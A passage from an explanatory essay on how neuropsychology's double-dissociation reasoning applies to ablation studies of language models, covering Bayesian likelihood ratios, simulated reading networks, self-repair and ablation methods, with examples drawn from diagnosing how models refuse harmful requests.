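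An earlier attempt by Saldaña Ulloa failed for a simpler reason. He had planned to count the cases in which a model produced a word without "comprehending" it. Production required the correct token to be the most probable of all, while comprehension required it only to be more probable than one competitor. For single-token words, success at production therefore guarantees success at comprehension, which makes half of the double dissociation logically impossible. Before looking for a double dissociation, researchers should check that the scoring allows each task to fail while the other succeeds.

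### An inference to the best explanation

Some critics dismiss double dissociation because of its limits, in papers with titles such as *Why double dissociations don't mean much*. Davies replies that they have refuted a rule that neuropsychologists did not rely on. A double dissociation does not logically entail separate modules, but evidence does not logically entail explanatory theories in any science. Teuber once called double dissociation necessary for "conclusive proof", but Lawrence Weiskrantz was already pointing out in 1968 that the inference was not logically sufficient. He later described it as "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

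Davies treats the argument from a double dissociation as an inference to the best explanation. The researcher lists the plausible explanations and asks which is the most probable given all the evidence, and which explains the most. Researchers used to settle readily on separate modules because that was often the only developed explanation. Computer simulations of neural networks have since added others. In one simulation by Plaut, lesions to different pathways produced a double dissociation even though both tasks used both pathways. Chater, one of the critics, also accepts that data from patients can constrain theories if researchers judge each case on its merits. He and Davies therefore disagree less about logic than their conclusions might suggest. Their remaining disagreement is about how far a particular double dissociation should change one's mind.

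Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate this. Take the odds that two tasks use separate routes, meaning the probability of separate routes divided by the probability of a single route. A double dissociation changes these odds as follows:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of finding a double dissociation if there are separate routes, divided by its probability if there is only one. Davies illustrates it with an imaginary brain that has only two locations. He assumes that the probability of a double dissociation between two patients is 0.001 if there is a single route. If there are two routes, he considers two equally likely arrangements. In the first, the routes are mixed together across the brain, and the probability is again 0.001. In the second, each route occupies one location, and the probability is 0.1 if the patients have lesions in different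 places and zero if they have lesions in the same place. Averaging over these possibilities gives 0.0255 for two routes, so the likelihood ratio is 25.5.

If the examiner also knows that the lesions are in different places, the likelihood ratio rises to 50.5. This partly supports Teuber's original definition, and it applies well to language models, where the researcher always knows where a lesion is. But a likelihood ratio of 25.5 is not conclusive. If a single route had been 100 times more probable beforehand, it would still be about four times more probable afterwards.

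Davies's figures are invented, but simulations can supply real ones. Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained a single-route network to produce the plurals of nouns and the past tenses of verbs. They made 13,720 lesions to copies of it, each removing a random 1% of the connections. By their strictest definition, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and one lesion did the reverse. The probability that two randomly chosen lesions form a double dissociation is therefore 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. To get the likelihood ratio, Davies suggests doing the same damage to a network with two separately trained routes. The imbalance between 126 and one is also informative, because Plunkett and Bandelow would expect more equal numbers from two separate routes.

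The figure of 1.3 in a million applies only to two lesions chosen at random. Someone who examined all 13,720 lesions and reported the most striking pair would certainly have found a double dissociation, even though the network has a single route. Ablation studies of language models often search hundreds of sites in this way, so the likelihood ratio should use the probability that the whole search would find such a pair.

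## Can a network without separate modules show a double dissociation?

A double dissociation is weaker evidence for separate modules if systems without them can produce one too. Plunkett and Bandelow's single-route network did, but only for about one in a million pairs of random lesions. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes a reading network in which double dissociations were easier to find. Damage in one place mainly impaired abstract words and damage in another mainly impaired concrete words, yet no part of the network handled only one kind of word. Researchers have disagreed about what this proves. Some of the disagreement is only about what "module" means, but some matters for ablation studies, because language models also learn through many small changes to their weights.

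### Plaut's reading network

People with *deep dyslexia*, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, may read "forest" as "tree". They usually read concrete words, such as "table", better than abstract ones, such as "justice". Patient PW read 67% of concrete words correctly and 13% of abstract ones, while patient CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Each patient outscored the other on one type of word. This is a cross-over double dissociation, which a single shared resource cannot explain. However, different researchers tested the two patients and may have used words of different difficulty.

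Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, had built the network two years before Plaut's paper. It pronounces a written word by way of its meaning:

1. The spelling activates some of 32 letter units, which pass their activity through 10 hidden units (units between input and output) to 98 semantic units. Each semantic unit stands for one feature of meaning.
2. The semantic units exchange activity with 10 *clean-up* units, which pull a roughly correct pattern of features toward the exact meaning of a word that the network knows.
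3. The corrected pattern passes through another 10 hidden units to 61 units for speech sounds, which have 10 clean-up units of their own.

Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 20 concrete words, such as "tent" and "rope", and 20 abstract ones, until it settled on the right meaning and pronunciation for each. To represent concreteness, they gave concrete words many semantic features and abstract words few. After training, removing connections between the letter units and the first hidden units mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections that feed the semantic clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words.

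The double dissociation arises because concrete and abstract words come to depend on different connections during training. The many features of a concrete word send strong input to the clean-up units and drive them close to 0 or 1, and the clean-up units can then restore features that are missing or wrong. An abstract word sends only weak input, so most clean-up units stay near 0.5 and contribute little, and the direct route from spelling to meaning has to be accurate enough by itself. If damage to the direct route produces a rough pattern of features, the clean-up units can often repair it for a concrete word but not for an abstract one. Damage to the clean-up connections instead impairs most concrete words but spares many abstract ones, for which the direct route is enough.

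Plaut and Shallice checked this explanation in the undamaged network and found that the clean-up units behaved as described. But they had also predicted that, before clean-up, the network's internal states would reflect meaning more closely for abstract words than for concrete ones, and they found the opposite.

Random damage to either pathway of Plaut's network could produce either deficit, according to *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network* (Malharin and Magnuson, 2023). Malharin and Magnuson trained ten simpler networks, which map speech sounds directly to a set of interconnected semantic units, on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. Removing 10% to 80% of the connections from sound to meaning produced double dissociations at every level of damage, while removing connections among the semantic units impaired only concrete words. Lesions of the same size at the same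 site can thus cause opposite deficits, which is why Plaut warned against drawing conclusions from single patients.

### Double dissociations that disappear in larger networks

Some double dissociations in artificial networks occur only because the networks are small. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy a string of eight binary digits. There was one exception, the "sub-rule": if the first four digits were all 0 or all 1, the network had to flip the last three. The rule covered 224 strings and the sub-rule 32. These are some of the strongest dissociations they found after damaging the network:

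| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the sub-rule |
|---|---|---|
| All weights scaled by the same factor | 0% | 97% |
| Hidden unit 1 removed | 1% | 50% |
| Hidden unit 2 removed | 50% | 25% |
| A single connection removed | 42% | 0% |

Removing hidden unit 1 harmed the sub-rule more than the rule, and removing hidden unit 2 did the reverse. But Bullinaria and Chater did not regard such units as modules. The network had only about twice as many hidden units as the task required, so a few of them had a large effect on the output without performing any identifiable function on their own.

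Bullinaria later proposed a way to check for this problem. An output unit adds up the contributions of all the hidden units, and each contribution is the hidden unit's activity a multiplied by the weight w of its connection. The *contribution ratio* of hidden unit j is its share of the total:

C = wⱼaⱼ / Σ wₖaₖ

If three hidden units contribute 6, −5 and 3, the total is 4, and the ratio of the first unit's contribution to the total is 1.5. Removing that unit changes the total to −2 and reverses the answer. If 100 units contribute 0.04 each, the total is still 4, but every ratio is 0.01, and removing any one unit only lowers the total to 3.96.

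Bullinaria compared the distribution of these ratios in networks with 30 and with 100 hidden units, trained on the same task. With 30 hidden units, many ratios were greater than 1, so random damage made the output fluctuate wildly and could produce dissociations in either direction. Very few ratios exceeded 1 with 100 hidden units. He and Chater had found in 1995 that as they enlarged their networks, the apparent double dissociations became single ones, in which only regular items survived. Avoiding the problem can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

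A researcher can calculate a similar ratio in a language model, because each internal state is a sum of contributions from earlier layers. If one attention head supplies most of a state's component along the refusal direction, removing that head may stop the model from refusing, even if the head plays no part in recognizing harm.

In a large network, however, random damage can easily fail to reveal modules that do exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagined a network of 400 units in which 100 serve only long multiplication and another 100 only long division. A random lesion of 20 units would miss the division module only about 0.3% of the time, so nearly every such lesion would damage both modules. Finding no double dissociation after random damage is therefore weak evidence against modules.

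They also found that a standard significance test can exaggerate a dissociation. In 10,000 trials with random weights, where the network had learned neither the rule nor the sub-rule, the difference was significant at the 1-in-10,000 level on a chi-squared test 85 times, when about one was expected by chance. The test assumes that errors are independent, but errors on strings that share digits probably tend to occur together. Safety prompts that share a template could cause the same problem.

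### How frequency reverses what survives

Bullinaria's explanation of the remaining single dissociations starts with the fact that training a network on one item changes weights that other items also use. In his model of reading, extra training on "dint" improved the network's pronunciation of "tint", because both words need the same weight changes for "-int". Training on "pint" made it worse, and training on "comb" had little effect. Training on a regular item thus helps the network with similar regular items, while training on an irregular item interferes with similar items. Frequent items also have an advantage, because training more often applies the weight changes they need.

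Items that a network learns early tend to survive more damage than those it learns late. An output unit converts its total input s into a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a correct answer requires a value above 0.9, s must exceed 2.2. Suppose that, at the end of training, s is 10 for an item the network learned early and 4 for one it learned late. A lesion that reduces each total to 40% of its original value leaves 4 and 1.6, so the early item survives and the late one fails, although both use the same connections.

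Bullinaria tested the effect of frequency by training a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, presenting half of each kind 20 times as often as the other half. When frequency was equal, regular items survived more damage than irregular ones. But the network learned the frequent irregular items before the rare regular ones, and it kept them better under moderate damage. Under heavier damage, it kept the rare regular items better. Comparing a mildly damaged copy with a severely damaged one would therefore show a double dissociation, but only as a resource artifact.

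This explains a result that seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater's. In 1993 Virginia Marchman reported that damaging a network that formed English past tenses harmed its performance on regular verbs more than on irregular ones. But she had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones. Bullinaria argues that she mistook an effect of frequency for an effect of regularity.

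Natural frequencies can also bring back double dissociations in larger networks. Gonnerman, Harm and Andersen, in *The Role of Frequency in Modeling Double Dissociations*, repeated Bullinaria and Chater's simulations but gave the items frequencies from the English past tense. Double dissociations appeared in networks with 100 hidden units and, relatively rarely, in networks with 600.

Bullinaria eventually showed that even a cross-over double dissociation can occur in a network without specialized parts. He presented irregular items about 30 times as often as regular ones, so that the effects of frequency and regularity nearly balanced. He also had to compare two types of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections, which affected the two kinds of item at different rates. If ablating an attention head and pruning a set of weights produce a cross-over, it could therefore reflect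 the type of damage rather than its location, so it is safer to compare lesions of the same type.

### Equal lesions with unequal effects

Even lesions of the same type and severity can differ widely in their effects. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) made 1,065 lesions to copies of one network that formed plurals and past tenses, each time removing a random 3% of the connections. The scores on each kind of word followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and the scores on different kinds were only partly correlated. Some lesions therefore spared regular verbs and impaired irregular nouns, while others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett concluded that double dissociations can simply come from the tails of a distribution.

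The size of their tails depended partly on the test. The network had only 26 irregular nouns to learn, and before any damage it got 20 of them right, so a single word changed its relative score by five points. If each of the 26 words had an independent 70% chance of surviving a lesion, the standard deviation of the score would be about nine percentage points, compared with less than two for the 824 regular verbs. Juola and Plunkett also chose the stage of training at which the network performed worst, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. A safety benchmark with 25 prompts per category would produce scores about as noisy as those for the irregular nouns.

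Random lesions cannot show whether particular units have become specialized, so Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's copying task and removed one hidden unit at a time. On average, about five of the 16 removals in each network harmed the sub-rule more than the rule, and about four harmed the rule more than the sub-rule. In the one network they analyzed in detail, ten units encoded single input digits, and removing any of these impaired the rule. Three units encoded the sub-rule's patterns, and removing any of those impaired the sub-rule. The other three had no interpretable structure, and removing them had almost no effect.

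The match between structure and behavior was not always so close. In a network that Medler and colleagues trained on logic problems, removing unit 5 caused errors only on "if... then" problems, and removing unit 6 caused errors only on "not both" problems. Yet unit 5's activity showed that it also responded to "not both" problems. Ablation shows which abilities a network loses without a unit, but the unit may represent more than that. For example, a component may carry information about fraud even if ablating it leaves a model's refusals of fraud intact.

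### What the disagreement is about

Bullinaria and Plaut agree about what happens in Plaut's network. Bullinaria says they disagree only about whether to call the two damage sites "modules", and he suggests avoiding the word. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used it for systems that are innate, hard-wired and closed to outside information, while Max Coltheart defined it without requiring any of those properties. The clean-up pathway counts as a module in Davies's looser sense, since it contributes somewhat independently. But it is not a module specifically for concrete words, because abstract words use it too, though much less.

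Researchers disagree about whether a double dissociation requires any specialization. Medler and colleagues concluded that a network must have some functional localization to show one, while Juola and Plunkett concluded that chance is enough. Their experiments do not settle the question, because Medler and colleagues removed whole units from very small networks, where one unit can matter a great deal, and Juola and Plunkett removed scattered connections from a larger network.

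Repeated lesions can distinguish these explanations in a given network. A researcher could lesion one site 100 times, removing a different random tenth of its connections each time, and average the results, then do the same at another site. If lesions at one site impair one task more on average, and lesions at the other site impair the other task more, the two sites contribute differently to the two tasks. If each site produces both patterns about equally often, a pair of lesions that shows a striking double dissociation is probably a pair of extreme results from random variation. Both explanations are partly right for Plaut's network, where the site determined the usual deficit but individual lesions could produce the opposite one.

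A double dissociation can still be evidence against a particular theory. Single-route reading networks can reproduce patient KT's trouble with irregular words but not patient WB's inability to read invented words, and Bullinaria and Chater accept that this pair of patients seriously challenges single-route theories.

### Circuits for grammar and reasoning in language models

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether trained language models develop separate mechanisms for formal and functional skills, a division that some neuroscientists see in the human brain. *Formal* skills concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. *Functional* skills use language for something else, such as remembering which box contains an apple. The study used five tasks of each kind and five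 open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

For every task they looked for a *circuit*, a small set of connections between a model's components that is enough to perform the task. To test a circuit, they used activation patching to replace all activity outside it with activity from a contrasting input. For "The keys on the cabinet", the contrasting input was "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is" instead of "are". They measured the circuit's *faithfulness* as

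F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the intact model's score, m₀ is its score when all its activity comes from the contrasting input, and m_C is its score when only the circuit is preserved. They took the smallest circuit that reached 85%. On average, these circuits contained from 0.71% of a model's connections for verb agreement to 3% for recalling the colors of objects.

They first compared circuits by overlap, the number of shared connections divided by the number that belong to either circuit. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. These values are well above the roughly 0.01 expected for two random circuits with 2% of the connections each. But the circuits for formal tasks overlapped hardly more with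 one another than with those for functional tasks, so there was no sign of a unified grammar network.

Two circuits can also have a low overlap because they differ in size. A circuit with 0.71% of the connections cannot have an overlap above 0.24 with one that has 3%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how much of each smaller circuit was inside the larger ones, and found that functional circuits did not generally contain formal ones. The shared connections were mostly between feed-forward blocks and ran through the whole depth of the models.

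The result was different when they tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another, which they call *cross-task faithfulness*. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two kinds, depending on which kind of task the circuit came from. When they grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections. Still, the difference is between poor performance and almost none, since a typical formal circuit recovered only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task.

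The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while cross-task faithfulness depends mostly on the connections with large effects. Two circuits of 100 connections each might share only ten, for an overlap of about 0.05, and still perform each other's tasks fairly well if those ten have most of the effect on both tasks. In the version published in 2026, Hanna and colleagues concluded that formal tasks probably share a set of mechanisms, although not every formal task needs all of them.

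They also criticize earlier researchers who reported a "language network" in language models after setting selected neurons to zero and seeing performance fall. Those researchers selected neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. A few neurons in these models have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so this method is likely to pick them. Removing them could ruin almost any ability, so they may pose the same problem as the influential units in Bullinaria and Chater's small networks.

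The overlap figures show that safety research needs a baseline. An overlap of 0.11 between the circuits for refusing violent requests and those for refusing fraudulent ones would be little evidence of separate mechanisms if the circuits for two sets of violent requests overlapped no more than that. Hanna and colleagues studied models that had not been trained to refuse requests, so their results do not show how far different kinds of refusal share a mechanism.

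### Common and rare kinds of harmful request

Harmful requests differ in frequency, just as words do. A model's safety training might include thousands of requests for bomb instructions but only a few about tampering with a relative's heart medicine. If ablation then stops the model from refusing the medicine requests but not the bomb requests, training frequency alone could explain the dissociation, so the result would not establish that the researcher has found a mechanism specific to medicine.

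Refusal rates in the undamaged model may not reveal that it refuses one kind of request more strongly than another. Suppose the model refuses 99.995% of bomb requests and 99% of medicine requests. The rates look similar, but the log-odds of refusal, ln[p/(1 − p)], are 9.9 for bomb requests and 4.6 for medicine requests. If a lesion reduces both log-odds to a fifth of their original values, the model refuses 87.9% of bomb requests but only 71.5% of medicine requests, even though the lesion weakened both in the same proportion. The same confound arises when researchers prune parameters to suppress harmful output and one kind of harm persists longer than another.

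If two kinds of request differ only in frequency, the rarer kind should fail first wherever the damage is. If they also differ in regularity, the pattern may reverse as the damage increases. Requests for phishing emails might be rare in training but closely resemble one another, while requests about poisons might be common but require separate knowledge of each substance. As in Bullinaria's network, mild damage could then impair performance on the rarer phishing requests first, and heavier damage could impair performance on the less regular poison requests more.

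Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing requests with similar log-odds of refusal before the ablation and by comparing lesions of the same type at several severities. With a small open model, they could also test for it directly by training one copy on 2,000 examples of bomb requests and 100 of medicine requests, training another with these numbers reversed, and giving both the same series of lesions. If the category with fewer examples fails first in each copy, frequency explains the dissociation, and adding examples of that category is a sensible remedy. If medicine requests fail first in both copies, there must be another cause, perhaps how the model represents them.

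## What can ablation show about a model that already fails?

Neuropsychologists infer what a part of the brain does from what a patient can no longer do after losing it. This inference requires that the patient could do the task before the damage. A model that fails a safety discrimination doesn't meet that requirement, because it failed before anyone damaged it. Ablation shows whether a model's performance depends on some part of it, and when the model already fails, there is very little performance for ablation to reduce.

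Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests and 55% of harmless ones that resemble them, which gives a d′ of about 0.13. A lesion that destroyed the model's ability to tell them apart would lower d′ to zero. The *floor problem* is that a researcher could not distinguish this lesion from one that did nothing, because with 100 requests of each kind the standard error of d′ is about 0.18.

Three of the four faults should produce the same null result. If the information is missing, the two requests reach the model as the same text, and it will treat them alike whatever is ablated. If the model never learned the feature, there is no relevant state to ablate. If the representation is unread, ablation may remove it completely without changing the answer, because the answer did not depend on it. If the representation is entangled, ablation can change the answers without changing discrimination.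 For example, ablating a direction that mixes violent wording with harmful intent might cut the refusal rates for the two kinds of request from 60% and 55% to 10% and 9%. The refusals evidently depended on that direction, but d′ stayed near zero.

Ablation can still improve the performance of a model that is already at the floor. If removing some part makes the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, an internal state must have tracked the difference, so the failure was not due to missing information or an unlearned feature. As with a double dissociation picked from many lesions, the improvement could be due to chance, so the researcher should confirm it on new requests.

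Ablation studies usually avoid floor effects by excluding items the model already gets wrong. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four open models judge statements true or false. They kept a pair of statements only if the model judged both correctly, and their main experiments used 478 to 598 pairs per model, from a collection of 1,208 facts. This filter is sensible for studying how a discrimination works, but it discards the pairs that someone diagnosing a failure needs to examine.

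### Two ways around the floor

When a model already fails a task, researchers can use ablation on a related task that it still does correctly. For example, a model that refuses questions about violence in video games might answer correctly when asked whether the same questions concern a game or real life. Its correct answers rule out the possibilities that those questions lack the information needed to tell the two apart and that the model never learned the distinction. Ablation can then locate the part of the model that the correct answers depend on. If removing a direction from the model's activations lowers accuracy on the game question from 98% to 55%, that direction probably carries the distinction. However, the model may have worked out the distinction only because it was asked, so the researcher still has to check that the same representation is present when the model is deciding whether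 to refuse.

The other solution is to ablate a copy of the model that succeeds. Developers save copies, called *checkpoints*, at different stages of training. Suppose the failing checkpoint has a d′ of 0.1, and a later one, trained on pairs of similar requests, has a d′ of 2.5. If a lesion in the later checkpoint lowers d′ to 0.3, the researcher knows which part to examine in the earlier one. If that part already separated the two kinds of request, the extra training probably connected its output to the answer. If it did not, the training may have created the feature that separates them, or it may have built a new route to the answer and left an older, unused representation elsewhere.

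This comparison assumes that the two checkpoints are organized in much the same way. Some evidence suggests that further training preserves this organization. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) damaged original models and versions trained to follow instructions. The trained versions showed 81% fewer symptoms overall, but the pattern of symptoms across lesions was similar, with an average correlation of 0.857. A lesion map from one checkpoint may therefore predict fairly well where another is vulnerable, but not how much damage it will suffer.

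### When other parts make up for the loss

Even in a model that succeeds, lesioning an important part can have little effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters that completed facts, such as the sport a baseball player played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted token. The *total effect* is how much that score falls when the researcher replaces the layer's output and lets all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input.

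Later layers compensated for the ablation. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. They named this self-repair after the Hydra, the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the predicted token's score, also lowered it less once the ablated attention layer was no longer raising it.

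The amount of damage that self-repair can hide is clearest in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model whose circuit for one task is well understood. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three attention heads that mainly supply the name. The model's margin, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze the backup heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so self-repair had hidden about two thirds of the damage.

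Researchers disagree about what happens in such cases. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active when the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on. In each of their models, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the true-or-false verdict. They varied the signal in these core neurons by steps and found that the contribution E of most other neurons they examined followed a straight line:

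E(λ) = own + γλ

The *dose* λ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal values, 0 when they favor neither answer, and −1 when they have the values they would take for the opposite statement. A neuron with a negative γ is a *counterweight*. For example, if "own" is 1 and γ is −3, the neuron's contribution (own + γλ) is −2 in the intact model and +1 once the core signal is gone. The neuron follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to compensate for the lost signal.

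Ahmad and colleagues found reliable slopes for 68 of 81 neurons and other directions, of which 52 were counterweights. If a component switched on only after a failure, its response would stay flat and then rise, but lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied one task with a one-word answer, and they vouch for the linear fit only at doses between −1 and 1. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports more mixed results. As it removed ten heads from a small model one at a time, backup heads contributed more and suppressing heads gradually stopped suppressing. But when it cut only the direct path from the removed heads to the backups, the backups hardly responded, so they must depend on a less direct signal.

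A model may fail because a counterweight, a component that works against the correct distinction, is too strong. In the Qwen model that Ahmad and colleagues studied, one such neuron lowered the combined margin for a true and a false statement by 5.7, while the whole model's margin was 18.8. In a model with a weaker core signal, a counterweight of that size could hide a distinction that the model represents, and ablating the counterweight could raise d′ from the floor.

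Backups are harder to find. Gong and colleagues proved that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in the intact model, because removing either one alone has no effect. Their method measures each part's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main parts, then ranks the parts by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. On a wider set of mechanisms, the ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to name the main parts first. Nobody can name them for a discrimination the model fails, unless a successful checkpoint reveals them.

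### Farah's objection to locality

Psychologists have long debated the same difficulty. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticized what she called the *locality assumption*, that the undamaged components of the mind keep working as they did before the injury. She argued that the assumption is "probably not correct in general", and that neuropsychologists could instead treat processing as graded, distributed and interactive.

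In one of her three examples, some patients cannot say whose face they are looking at, yet respond differently to familiar faces on indirect tests. If locality holds, the natural conclusion is that an intact recognition system has lost its connection to conscious report. If it doesn't hold, the recognition system itself may be damaged, with enough function left for the indirect tests but not for naming the person. A similar doubt arises when a probe finds a distinction that a model's answers don't reflect. The representation may be intact but unused, or it may be too weak to change the answer.

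Burton and Bruce replied in *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) that one can reject locality without accepting that representations are distributed, and that many neuropsychologists already avoided assuming locality. In *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?* (1997), Goel, Nichelli and Grafman asked in what sense Farah's computer models violated the assumption. Farah replied in *More interactions on the interactive brain* (1997) that critics had mistaken her claim that modularity does not always hold for a claim that it never does. She wrote that they had also confused locality with localization, the idea that a function has a particular place in the brain. She maintained that new empirical methods would not solve the problem.

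In language models, the answer to Goel and colleagues' question depends on what "working as before" means. Each undamaged part still turns inputs into outputs by the same rule, but its inputs have changed, so its contribution may have changed too. Subtractivity holds in the same limited sense, but the drop in performance no longer equals what the missing part contributed. Researchers can measure the discrepancy by recording the other parts before and after the ablation, or by freezing them, which imposes locality artificially. McGrath and colleagues found that most later attention layers barely changed, which fits Farah's modest claim better than the strong one.

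### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A researcher who ablates a unit has to put some value in its place. *Zero ablation* sets the unit to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over a set of prompts, and *resample ablation* gives it the value it had on another prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since nothing makes it a neutral value for the model. If a unit is never near zero in normal use, zeroing it gives later layers an input that training did not prepare them for. The resulting errors may come from the strange input rather than the loss of information.

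Ahmad and colleagues' dose makes the differences measurable. If m is the midpoint between a unit's values on two paired prompts, Δ is its value on the other prompt minus its value on the present one, and v is the replacement, then

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a unit has a value of 6 on a harmful request and 4 on its harmless partner, and higher values make refusal more likely. The table gives the dose for the harmful request, where m is 5 and Δ is −2.

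| Replacement | Value | Dose (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 |
| Resample, from a harmless request | 4 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |

Zero and mean ablation both give the two requests the same value, so both remove any separation the unit provided. But zero ablation also sends a harmlessness signal five times as strong as a real harmless request would. The model may then stop refusing either kind of request, which is a large shift in the criterion. Anyone who looked only at refusals of harmful requests would greatly overestimate the unit's role in telling the two apart. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes more generally that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and the part that varies with the input, while mean ablation removes only the part that varies. The paper therefore treats a large effect of zero ablation as evidence that the model needs the head, not as an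 estimate of what the head does.

Mean ablation can also deliver an extreme dose, and this problem is worst for the cases that a model fails. Suppose the same unit has values of 5.6 and 5.4 on another pair, so that it barely distinguishes the two requests. Replacing 5.6 with the overall mean of 5 gives a dose of −5, as extreme as zero ablation on the earlier pair. A given replacement delivers a more extreme dose when the contrast between the two requests is smaller. Replacing each value with the midpoint of its pair avoids this.

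Resample ablation uses values that the unit takes on other prompts, but the result depends on which donor prompt supplies the value. A value from another harmful request may change nothing, and one from a harmless request may reverse the signal. When McGrath and colleagues used 15 donor prompts, the ablation removed a layer's direct effect on average, but individual donors gave very different results.

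The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy after each. The correlation between them was at least 0.988 in five models whose units average close to zero, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. A researcher can therefore check the averages first, and should be wary of any result that holds for only one kind of ablation.

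### Removing too little or too much

A lesion can also miss part of its target. In three of the four models Ahmad and colleagues studied, the core had two neurons, so changing one left the other still carrying part of the signal. Even the complete core accounted for only 53% to 57% of the verdict. In larger models, redundancy can hide a lesion's effects entirely. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after removing components from any single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters, but did when they damaged several layers at once.

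The opposite error is to remove more than the target. In the study of grammatical agreement, mean ablation of the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average. Ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop might have come from removing that many units, whichever they were. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a far more selective lesion in a model with 32 billion parameters. Zeroing the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to one domain of tasks lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in that domain and by 0.7 points in others.

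Random lesions of equal size may still do less damage overall than the real one, so Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the real set in depth and damage. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so finding the backups depended on which heads they removed and not only on how much damage this did.

An intervention can change behavior as expected for the wrong reason. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, cites earlier evidence that patching part of an internal state can activate a dormant pathway instead of the one that normally carries the feature. A patch that restores a failed discrimination might therefore create a new route to the right answer without showing why the original one failed.

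### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Several recent studies try to produce *aphasia*, the loss of language after brain damage, in language models. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (January 2026) that suitable lesions produce counterparts of both.

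They trained copies of two related models on transcripts from patients of each type and noted which components this training relied on most. Then they damaged the top 0.5% to 2% of those components in the original models and gave them the text-based parts of a clinical test scored from 0 to 100. Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size. One model with a Broca lesion replied only "Yes" when asked "How are you today?"

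These results are weak evidence for two distinct types of impairment. The clinical score adds up results for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so it measures the severity of a deficit but not its kind. In the first model, an ordinary network, the two types of lesion led to similar final scores. In the second, which sends each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks, Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster, but a difference in the amount of damage would also explain that. A dissociation would require the two types of lesion to affect the subtests differently. The intact models scored 94 to 95 and the clinical cut-off is 93.8, so even a very small loss counted as aphasia.

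Roll and colleagues made a stricter comparison in May 2026 by scoring lesioned models and patients for the same symptoms. They damaged seven types of weight matrix, four in attention and three in the feed-forward blocks, in every layer of five models with about a billion parameters. They set 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a matrix's weights to zero, with 0% as the intact baseline. The 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 scored records. Another language model checked each text for 21 symptoms, and Roll and colleagues compared the results with 6,000 samples of human speech, mostly from people with aphasia.

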